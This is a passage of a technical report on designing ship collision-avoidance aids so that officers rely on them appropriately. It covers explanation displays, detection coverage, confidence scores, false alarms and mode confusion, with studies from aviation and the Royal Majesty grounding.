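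The method also leaves out any criterion on which the alternative is better. In the example, the officer would not learn that the turn to port keeps the ship closer to its course. That omission hardly matters here, but leaving out such criteria means that every explanation favours the aid's own proposal.

### What four officers thought of the explanations

Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck-officer certificates. Each watched videos of a simulated eight-metre boat in four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. The program simulated each encounter ahead of time so that the explanation appeared before the boat had to turn. The officers could pause or rewind the videos.

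All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two trials. In the third, with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the COLREGs. The fourth accepted and remarked that seeing the alternative had helped him do so. In the last trial, one officer declined.

The three refusals resemble the Halland scenario in the Chalmers trials, where most navigators seemed to prefer an informal arrangement to the program's solution. A contrastive explanation can't settle that kind of disagreement, because the planner doesn't account for what two officers might agree by radio.

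The officers rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure they gave enough information to make a decision. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the track made the reason obvious. Another thought explanations could help in complex encounters with several ships, and even shorten reaction times. Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in complex encounters but can add workload in simple ones.

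That conclusion is plausible, but little evidence supports it. The evidence on workload comes from the officers' comments and one question about how explanations affected their ability to react quickly. Nobody made the same decisions without explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations improved the decisions. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

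The suggestion to provide explanations on demand is still sensible, and it fits the Army results. Three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Having that choice would let the officer on the cargo ship compare the aid's turn with the one he was about to make, which is probably the comparison he cares about most.

### Why an explanation can't reveal a missed vessel

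A planner calculates collision risk from the vessels the aid is tracking. A boat the sensors have missed adds nothing to the calculated risk of any manoeuvre, so it can't change the proposal or the explanation.

If a wooden boat without AIS lay to starboard of the cargo ship and the radar had not picked it up, the costs in the table would stay the same. The explanation would still give a passing distance of 0.9 miles, which is correct for the vessel the aid has detected, but the turn would take the ship towards the wooden boat. A longer explanation would have the same gap because it would draw on the same list of vessels. It could even make matters worse by giving the officer a good reason to accept the turn. The study by Jose and colleagues could not expose this problem because its simulated system had every vessel's exact position.

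The perception layer can help the officer notice what the aid has missed. If he sees a light through the window but no mark for it on the display, he knows the aid has left it out of the calculation. This is a reason to depart slightly from van de Merwe and colleagues' order, in which perception comes last. A supervisor may well want to see the decision first, but he cannot notice an omission if the display shows only the decision. Tracked vessels and the limits of detection should therefore stay visible, while the detailed sensor data can remain in the last layer.

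### Displaying coverage

The officer may not see the boat either, so the display should also show where the aid could have missed one. A ring around the ship's symbol could mark the detection distance for small boats given in the capability statement. When the rain gauge passes its threshold, the ring's radius could shrink from three miles to one. The area inside the ring would fall to a ninth, a change that is hard to overlook on a chart.

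If the ring looks empty, an officer may assume there is no boat inside it, although the aid detects some boats late or not at all. Colouring the inside green would encourage this mistake. Shading the water outside the ring and labelling the line "small boats: 95 in 100 detected by here" would be better. The same shading could cover a sector where a camera has failed, or a strip near a quay where the land mask makes the software ignore echoes.

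Each vessel's mark should also show which sensor found the vessel and when that sensor last detected it. A mark that the aid has been moving by calculation alone for 40 seconds should look different from one that the radar has just confirmed. Otherwise the officer may steer to avoid a position the vessel has already left.

### Displaying uncertainty

Besides missing some vessels because of limited coverage, the aid may have errors in the positions and tracks of those it detects. In the original encounter, the small vessel's predicted position could be wrong by about 260 metres, so with a calculated CPA of 185 metres, the true passing distance could be anything from zero to about 445 metres. Displaying this CPA as "0.10 miles" suggests more precision than the aid has. The aid could instead draw the predicted track as a band that widens with time.

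The officer doesn't need a band for every vessel. The ship has to turn at both ends of that range, so the uncertainty does not affect his decision. It would if the calculated CPA were 0.6 miles and his minimum 0.5, because the same error of 260 metres, or 0.14 miles, would put the true figure between 0.46 and 0.74 miles, above or below his limit. Showing the band only when it crosses the limit would keep the chart readable and draw attention to the cases where a better measurement could change the decision.

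In older experiments, such displays did not always help. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies of transparency. Information about an automated system's reasoning generally improved people's performance, but in some studies adding more information made it worse. The results for uncertainty conflicted. In one study, situation awareness improved when people saw the system's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when they also saw uncertainty. In another, people trusted the system more only when it displayed uncertainty. Usability ratings rose in one study and fell in another.

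A designer should therefore test the ring and the band on officers before adopting them, using the prediction method from the expectations research. The designer could pause the simulator and ask "Could there be a boat here?" about an empty patch of water to see whether officers read the shading correctly. A single confidence score beside the proposal would not replace the ring and the band, because software that has missed a boat would calculate the score without taking that boat into account.

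### Explanations written by language models

A template can describe only the costs that its programmer anticipated. Language models can respond to almost any question, so they could in principle explain far more. Models that also accept images can recognise hazards that depend on what an object means. For example, a diver's flag is small and easy for a vessel to avoid, but it signals that people may be under the water nearby.

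Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested foundation models for use between an alert and a remote operator taking control. Their program draws numbered paths over the water on a camera image. A model picks one, or holds the vessel in position, and writes a few lines about what it has recognised, why it matters and what to do. The operator can override it at any time with a joystick.

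The models recognised some hazards much better than others in 40 harbour scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.72 and 0.99 for understanding fires, but between 0.07 and 0.62 for diver's flags, which they often confused with buoys. Another language model graded them, so the scores are approximate. The best model chose a path that human judges accepted in six of the ten flag scenes, while a simple rule of keeping to starboard succeeded in seven. Across all 40 scenes, the best model did better than that rule, with 68 per cent against 50. These models were from 2025. Later ones may recognise the flag more often, but a maker would have to show this with new tests.

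Christensen and colleagues also ran the program five times on a real vessel near a diver's flag, with an operator ashore. They triggered the alert by hand. In the run they describe, the chosen model recognised the flag and advised keeping well clear, but took about 30 seconds to respond. In that time, the cargo ship and the other vessel would get more than 400 metres closer.

The operators preferred short phrases to dense text. They disliked dividing their attention between the map and the camera, and asked for the hazard's label, distance and bearing on the camera image. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected the hazard and whether it was still tracking it. Five runs of one scenario are enough to suggest improvements to a display, but not to measure how well people perform with it.

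Aviation researchers are experimenting with similar tools. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a program that connects a language model to a flight simulator and uses flight data, weather and aircraft manuals to give advice, such as which alternative airport to use after a failure. An initial evaluation with professional pilots looked at whether its advice was relevant.

### Whether fluent text makes wrong advice more persuasive

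A model that mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy can describe the buoy as clearly as it would have described the flag. The most direct evidence on how people respond to such text comes from outside navigation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, together with a language model's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

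| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | **46.9%** |

People were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw an argument for it. Only arguments both for and against an answer clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and they also increased acceptance of right ones. Palod and colleagues describe the full reasoning text as persuasive regardless of correctness too, but in their figures it barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers.

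Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent could easily be due to chance, and even the lower figure for two-sided arguments needs confirmation. Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the two-sided one. People's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them catch mistakes, which is relevant to the four deck officers.

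Other experiments had different results on how much explanations lead people to over-rely on AI. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that visible inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change how accurately people decided or how much they relied on the recommendation.

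The form of the explanation may matter as much as its content. In a tutoring exercise described in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning made participants significantly more likely to accept wrong suggestions (p = 0.004), while highlighting the relevant passage had no significant effect (p = 0.48). If this carries over to ships, marking the vessel that prompted a turn would be safer and quicker to read than a paragraph about it.

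Mistakes in an explanation can make operators less confident in an aid even when its actions are sound. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports a simulated driving study with 232 participants, who became less confident in an automated car's driving when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was the same. An officer who reads a garbled reason for a correct turn might reject the turn.

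None of these experiments gave an officer on a bridge a wrong proposal with a well-written argument for it. Until one does, the cautious choice is to take the reasons from the planner and keep the language model away from urgent decisions. A template filled with the planner's figures can be incomplete, but it describes the calculation that produced the turn. Text that a language model writes afterwards may have no connection to that calculation. Palod and colleagues' one-sided arguments, for example, came from a different model than the answers did.

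### A display for the cargo ship

The designer can now assign each piece of information to the moment when the officer needs it.

| When | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Throughout the watch | The active mode; tracked vessels, with the sensor and time of the last detection; the detection ring for small boats; shading over areas the sensors don't cover |
| When the aid proposes a turn | The planned track and the other vessels' predicted positions along it; "Turn 30° to starboard, speed unchanged"; one line for the turn and one against |
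| When the officer asks | A comparison with a manoeuvre of his choice; the rules applied; the aid's full inputs |

The line in favour might read "Passes at 0.9 miles, follows head-on rule", and the line against "Shoal 1.5 miles ahead on new course". The line against gives the officer something specific to check before he presses the button. The software should take it from the chart, the coverage data and the criteria on which the proposal does worse, because he would learn to skip a stock warning. If it finds nothing in those sources, it should leave the line out.

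A language model could still be useful when there is no hurry, for example to answer questions about an encounter after the watch. During the encounter, a 30-second wait would use a sixth of the three minutes the officer has after a small boat appears in heavy rain.

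## Matching reliance to reliability

An officer can read the display correctly and still accept a bad turn or refuse a good one. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these failures misuse, which is relying on automation that is not up to the job, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

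A measure against misuse can easily cause disuse. Frequent warnings about the aid's weaknesses might stop the cargo ship's officer from accepting a wrong turn in heavy traffic, but they might also discourage him from using the aid in open water, where it is nearly always right.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that influences reliance without fully determining it. An officer may trust the aid but have no time to switch it on. He may also distrust it but accept the turn it recommends because he is too busy to work out his own.

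In their account, calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. The cargo ship's aid proposes the correct turn in 97.1 per cent of encounters, so an officer who expects it to be right about 97 per cent of the time is well calibrated on average. But the aid is right in 99 per cent of simple encounters and only 80 per cent of complex ones. If the officer expects 97 per cent in both, his trust lacks resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. He will expect about three wrong proposals in 100 complex encounters, when there will be about 20.

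Trust also has to match the function and the moment, which Lee and See call specificity. If the autopilot has carried out every accepted turn perfectly for a year, the officer has good reason to trust the autopilot, but no reason to conclude that the aid is good at detecting wooden boats. His trust in detection should also fall within minutes when heavy rain cuts the detection distance from three miles to one, and recover when the rain stops. An officer whose trust reflects only the aid's record over the past year won't make that adjustment.

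### Measuring what officers accept and reject

Researchers can measure reliance directly by recording the share of correct proposals an officer accepts and the share of wrong proposals the officer rejects. Both figures are necessary, because an officer who accepts every proposal scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people get no better at catching mistakes, as happened in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Antwerp survey could not have revealed such a pattern, because all its advice was correct.

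Even the two rates can flatter an aid, since an officer may accept a proposal that he had already thought of himself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again. This allows two stricter measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas. In terms of the cargo ship, they are:

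relative AI reliance = wrong plans the officer changed to match correct advice / all wrong plans that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right plans the officer kept against wrong advice / all right plans that met wrong advice

Suppose the officer accepts 75 of the 80 correct proposals in complex encounters, or 94 per cent. If 60 of the 80 matched his own plan, the aid could have improved his decision only in the other 20, and he switched to its proposal in 15 of those. His relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Suppose he also rejects 15 of the 20 wrong proposals, and that his own plan was right in 18 of those 20 cases. His relative self-reliance is 15 out of 18, or 83 per cent.

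These measures apply only when the aid gives advice. To cover boats the aid misses, a test should also record how long the officer takes to report a boat visible through the window but not on the display.

Asking officers how far they trust the aid would be much easier than measuring how much they rely on it, but their answers are probably only a rough guide to their behaviour. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, compared trust ratings with behaviour in two experiments in which students steered a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance aid. In the first, the correlation between a student's rated trust and how often they followed the advice was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In the second, the correlation was 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained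 in each. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more.

People's confidence in their own decisions is no better a substitute. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations of an AI's predictions, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 per cent. A designer can use a questionnaire to help learn why an officer rejected a proposal, but not to establish whether officers reject the right ones.

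### What selective checking gains

Matching reliance to reliability can reduce errors, as the 1,000 encounters in the capability statement illustrate. An officer who accepts every proposal lets through all 29 errors, nine in simple encounters and 20 in complex ones. If he instead checks only the 100 complex encounters, catches 15 of the 20 errors there and wrongly rejects five of the 80 correct proposals, the total falls to 19. These are the nine simple errors, the five complex errors he missed and the five he introduced.

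It might seem safer to check everything. If he were exactly as good at checking simple encounters as complex ones, the result would be far worse:

| What the officer checks | Checks | Wrong proposals accepted | Correct proposals rejected | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 29 | 0 | **29** |
| Complex encounters | 100 | 14 | 5 | **19** |
| Everything | 1,000 | 7 | 61 | **68** |

In simple encounters there are very few errors to catch and 891 correct proposals to reject by mistake. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the officer catches, and *f* the share of correct ones he wrongly rejects. Checking reduces errors only if:

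*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

For complex encounters, the two sides are 0.15 and 0.05, so checking helps. For simple ones, they are 0.0075 and about 0.06, so checking adds errors. A real officer would probably make fewer mistakes in simple encounters, but checking would reduce errors there only if he wrongly rejected fewer than about one in 130 correct proposals.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The officer has to recognise which encounters are complex, and if he recognised only half, he would avoid five errors instead of ten. Whenever he rejects a wrong proposal, his own turn has to be right. The calculation also counts every wrongly rejected proposal as an error, although his alternative might be safe but slower, and it treats all errors as equally serious. Avoiding ten errors takes 100 checks, and the vessels keep closing during each check.

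The officer can use the aid's reliability to decide where to check, but he still needs evidence about the particular encounter, such as a light with no mark on the display or a shoal on the new course. Calibration does not mean accepting 80 per cent of proposals because the aid is right 80 per cent of the time. If he accepted 80 of the 100 complex proposals at random, he would on average accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 correct ones, making 32 errors. Accepting all 100 would result in only 20.

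### A confidence score that did not improve reliance

An obvious way to help the operator is to display how confident the aid is in each proposal. Pharmer and colleagues tested this in the second of their two ship experiments, which they first reported in *When Transparency Fails* (2022). Fifty-six psychology students each worked through 40 encounters online, each with one other ship to avoid. The aid, Caskade, made its recommendation 16 seconds into the encounter. Students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a wide or narrow turn to either side, or stay on course. After each encounter, they received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules.

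In eight encounters, Caskade correctly advised staying on course. In the other 32 it recommended a turn, and 24 of those recommendations were right. Half the students also saw a confidence percentage, which was lower for encounters in which it was harder to tell which turn was safer. Caskade made more errors in those encounters. The last column covers both groups of students:

| Difficulty | Encounters | Displayed confidence | Advice correct | Students followed advice |
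|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The confidence score made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Students who saw it followed 75.3 per cent of the turn recommendations, compared with 72.2 per cent for students who didn't. They followed 76.2 per cent of correct recommendations, compared with 74.5 per cent for the other group, and 60.6 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 51.3 per cent. The last difference is the opposite of what a useful score would produce, though it could be due to chance. Passing distances and trust ratings didn't differ significantly either.

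Students followed the aid less when the problem was harder, with or without the confidence score. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite. They think the students learned from their scores that Caskade made more mistakes on hard problems, and so trusted it less. The students may also have overestimated their own judgement. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that no form of transparency suits every case, and suggest that showing the outcomes of different manoeuvres might work better than a confidence score.

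The confidence score may have been part of the problem, although the experiment did not test this. Caskade's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points between the easiest and hardest encounters, but the score varied by only 15. It was too low when the aid was always right and too high when the aid was often wrong. The score ranked the encounters correctly, but a student who saw 67 per cent instead of 77 had little reason to behave differently.

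Instructions given beforehand looked more promising. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, 72 students learned that the aid took the collision rules into account. They followed 72 per cent of its correct turn recommendations and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. In a 2020 experiment without this feature, the corresponding rates were 66 and 85 per cent. Both differences are in the right direction, but the researchers had changed the aid's calculations as well as the instructions, and different students took part.

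The results show that a confidence score can be broadly valid and still have no visible effect. However, the participants were novices facing one ship on their own computers, so the results do not establish how an officer would use such a score.

### When confidence displays and practice have helped

Other researchers have had better results. In a 2013 driving-simulator experiment, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed a symbol when the automation was uncertain, which left drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study in which assistance with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than assistance without them. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question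 increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent.

One reason for the mixed results is that a low score helps only if the person can do better than the aid. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted more high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. On the cargo ship, a low score in fog might lead the officer to reject a proposal when he has no better information. The score would be more useful when the camera has failed but he can see the other vessel clearly.

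People can also learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help them. Each participant did this 50 times and found out immediately after each answer whether it was correct.

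| The AI's confidence score | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Participants coped well with scores that were consistently too high or too low, but had much more difficulty with reversed scores. In the reversed-score group, 44 per cent failed to exceed 60 per cent accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups.

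For this kind of learning to work, the aid's confidence must distinguish right proposals from wrong ones and keep the same meaning from one encounter to the next. Li and Steyvers made their scores so informative that an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time. Caskade's scores were much less informative. An officer at sea also rarely gets immediate feedback, since a safe passage doesn't prove the proposed turn was the best one. Officers therefore have to practise in a simulator, where an instructor knows the right answer.

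Practice should include failures that the aid does not announce. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people learned to use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who were given wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's conclusions more thoroughly, though still not completely. This approach can be used with an aid that doesn't estimate its own confidence, but the simulated failures must resemble the real ones. The cargo ship's officers should therefore practise with wooden boats that never appear on the display as well as with alarms for a dead camera.

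Showing more information alongside the score can make operators more complacent. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), people supervised a convoy while software suggested route changes. When they knew little about the alternative route, seeing some of the software's reasoning reduced complacent acceptance, but further information that they found ambiguous increased it again. Letting operators choose the amount of detail may not help. In an experiment by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*), people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but choosing the level themselves brought no further gain over a fixed one.

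### False alarms

False alarms make officers more likely to stop using a navigation aid. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, note that frequent false or unnecessary alerts can lead people to switch a system off. Ford accepted a serious gap in BlueCruise's braking partly to avoid such alerts.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter takes control from the pilot to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and it successfully avoids nuisance interventions. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, so the system acts only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up. Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots. A navigation aid on a cargo ship can't wait that long, because a loaded ship responds too slowly to its rudder. The aid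 has to warn while the danger is still uncertain, so some of its warnings will be false.

Suppose the aid picks up 1,000 faint echoes during a passage, of which ten are small boats and the rest are waves. The makers can choose between two invented settings:

| Setting | Boats flagged | Waves flagged | Alerts that are real | Boats missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 9 | 50 | 15% | 1 |
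| Strict | 7 | 10 | 41% | 3 |

With the sensitive setting, an officer who investigates every alert will find nothing five times out of six, and may stop investigating. The strict setting is less annoying but misses two more boats. A designer could use both settings. Any echo that passes the sensitive test would get a faint mark on the chart, and an alarm would sound only if the echo also passes the strict test and has a small CPA. The officer could then glance at the faint marks when he looks out of the window.

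This works only if the aid's confidence that an echo is a boat suits the waters the ship is in. If 100 of the 1,000 echoes were boats, as they might be off a busy marina, the sensitive setting would flag 90 boats and about 45 waves, so two in three alerts would be real. An echo there is more likely to be a boat than the same echo in the open sea. An aid tuned near the marina would greatly overstate the chance that an echo offshore was a boat, and the officer would soon learn to ignore it.

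### Trust after a first failure

According to Hobbs and Li, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after a mistake. In one study they cite, a pilot thought that a single mistake by an automatic ground collision system would probably make pilots turn it off. The Chalmers navigators quickly dismissed AIM after an early disagreement, which suggests that ship's officers may react similarly.

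How far an officer's trust should fall after a late detection depends on what he already knew. The makers of the cargo ship's aid recorded 190 timely detections in 200 clear-weather approaches. One more late detection would lower that rate from 95.0 to 94.5 per cent, which is no reason to switch the aid off. But an officer who has never read the statement and believed that the aid detects every boat now knows he was wrong, but doesn't know by how much.

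If the approaches are independent and the aid is working normally, three or more late detections in five approaches would happen about once in 860 sets of five. An officer who sees this many would have good reason to suspect a fault, or conditions outside the operating envelope, and to stop relying on detection for the rest of the watch. The aid could keep this count itself by recording the distance at which each boat first appeared, provided that someone or something eventually detects the boat.

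After a failure, the display should identify which function failed, so that the officer does not lose trust in all of them. A message such as "Small boat first detected at 0.8 miles" gives him a reason to keep a better lookout but not to doubt the autopilot. If the aid proposed a wrong turn with a low confidence score, the mistake is evidence that the score works. If the score was high, the officer should trust both the score and the aid's proposed turns less. The makers can make this distinction for him only if the aid records its confidence when it proposes the turn.

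### Prompts when an officer relies too much

An aid could also watch for signs of over-reliance and intervene, but the right intervention depends on how much the officer trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that explanations supporting an AI's answer can cause over-reliance, but proposes that they may be useful when trust is low, because they could keep a person from dismissing good advice. An officer who already accepts too much of the aid's advice needs a reason to question it instead.

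It is hard to detect when an operator accepts the aid's advice too readily. In a simple encounter, he may approve a turn within two seconds, without looking at the other vessels on the chart, because he has already watched the approaching ship for ten minutes and reached the same conclusion. If the aid interrupted him after every quick approval, it would do so most often in simple encounters, where it makes the fewest errors.

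A prompt to check the aid's proposal should depend on both the operator's behaviour and the aid's likely error rate. On a cargo ship, it might appear when the operator quickly accepts a turn in traffic with several vessels, and direct him to something he can check: "New course passes ahead of the fishing vessel. Confirm?" If low confidence triggers the prompt, the aid must be less confident in its wrong proposals than in its right ones, because otherwise the prompt would not appear during its worst mistakes.

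Designers can avoid some of this dependence with cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, and list showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. However, 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, often in tasks unrelated to their work, and few involved time pressure like that on a ship.

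For the cargo ship, the officer could mark his intended turn on the chart before the aid shows its own. He would accept the aid's turn if the two agree, and the display would compare them if they differ. This would also keep him in practice at judging traffic. Marking a turn might take 20 seconds, which he can spare at six miles but not at one. When time is short, the aid should skip this step and show its proposal at once.

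The designer could require this step whenever the aid tracks three or more vessels nearby. This rule needs no confidence score, but the aid can count only the vessels it has detected. If it misses a boat, it could treat a complex encounter as simple and skip the extra check when the officer needs it. The rule should therefore also apply in heavy rain and in waters where the chart or local knowledge indicates many small craft.

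## Making clear which mode is active

Suppose the officer of the cargo ship accepts a turn of 30 degrees to starboard, and the small vessel passes safely to port, but there is now a shoal 1.5 miles ahead. If the autopilot is still following the planned route, it will turn the ship back in time. If accepting the turn has switched it to holding a heading, the ship will continue straight and, at 15 knots, reach the shoal in six minutes. The officer can't tell from the ship's motion which mode is active, because the ship is on the same steady course in either mode.

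A mode determines what a system does by itself and how it interprets an operator's input. For example, following a route and holding a heading are two modes of an autopilot. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, attributes the resulting mistakes to a combination of a person who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes, and a designer can work on both.

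### How operators lose track

The simplest cause of mode errors is a control that does different things in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control that turns off the television when the viewer meant to start the DVD player. A control can also have no effect in one mode. In October 2024, the crew of the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* concluded that their thruster controls had failed, but the ship was still on autopilot. According to gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight*, nobody checked whether the autopilot was on, and the ship continued for about 635 metres, grounding several times, before the crew disengaged it.

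Modes can also change without a command. An aircraft may protect its speed by leaving the mode its pilot selected, and a ship's autopilot may stop following a route when it loses the satellite signal. These fallbacks are often sensible, since the alternative may be not steering at all, but they become dangerous when the system doesn't alert the operator to the change.

Finally, two modes may look alike. The screen may use the same word or nearly the same colour for both, or the vehicle may behave the same way in both until something happens. On a straight leg in calm water, a ship holding a heading moves exactly like one following a route. The officer discovers the difference at the next turn, when there may be little room left.

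### What airline pilots found surprising

Airliners acquired many automatic modes in the 1980s, so aviation has the older evidence. Sarter and Woods studied how pilots used the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route and through its climbs and descents. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, they argue that the flexibility of many modes also burdens operators, because each new mode gives them more to know and monitor.

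For a survey published in 1992, researchers asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe occasions when the aircraft's automation had surprised them. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Most of these described the same change, which occurs after a pilot has selected a fixed rate of climb or descent. If the aircraft's speed leaves its target range, the system stops holding the selected rate in order to protect the speed. The aircraft may then descend much faster or slower although nobody has touched the controls. Pilots found such changes hard to follow on the displays.

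Another 38 reports concerned how the system calculated and flew its vertical path. In one, the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the display showed it would start down. Air traffic control had kept it at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots had not entered the new altitude. When they started the descent themselves, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. Six pilots also reported that they could not leave the approach mode when they needed to. One crew, close to the ground and with a controller waiting for them to turn, tried two other modes and then turned off all the automation.

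Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. The reports therefore show what kinds of surprise occur, but not how often. Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots gives a better idea of how common surprises were. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent said there were modes and features they did not understand. The 737 pilots' ratings were similar.

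The Ohio State researchers then had 20 experienced pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with tasks chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. In one task, a controller directed the pilots off their route, and they had to know under what conditions the system would rejoin it. The pilots handled standard tasks well, but had gaps in their knowledge that could affect them in unusual situations when time was short. So an officer who uses an autopilot competently every day may still misunderstand its modes.

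An on-screen mode label helps less than a designer might hope. Sarter and two other colleagues later recorded where 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a simulated flight. The pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic readings far more than the mode labels, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

Such failures can be fatal. In 1994, a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The first officer had accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway, and the pilots kept trying to push the nose down against it. An article on mode awareness (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008) covers the crash and new standards for flight-guidance systems, which were not complete until 2006.

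### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening, it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how a change of mode in one instrument led to the grounding.

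About 52 minutes after departure, the satellite receiver's antenna cable came loose. Apart from a brief recovery, the receiver had no satellite signal for the rest of the voyage. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. This method does not account for sideways drift from wind and current.

The receiver chirped for one second to signal the change. It also displayed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning, on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm.

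The receiver also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read this marker, because the company expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank data or no data. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any connected device would read the marker. The autopilot therefore kept using the positions, and the console switched from satellite positions to estimated ones without any visible change.

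The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm could not detect an error in them.

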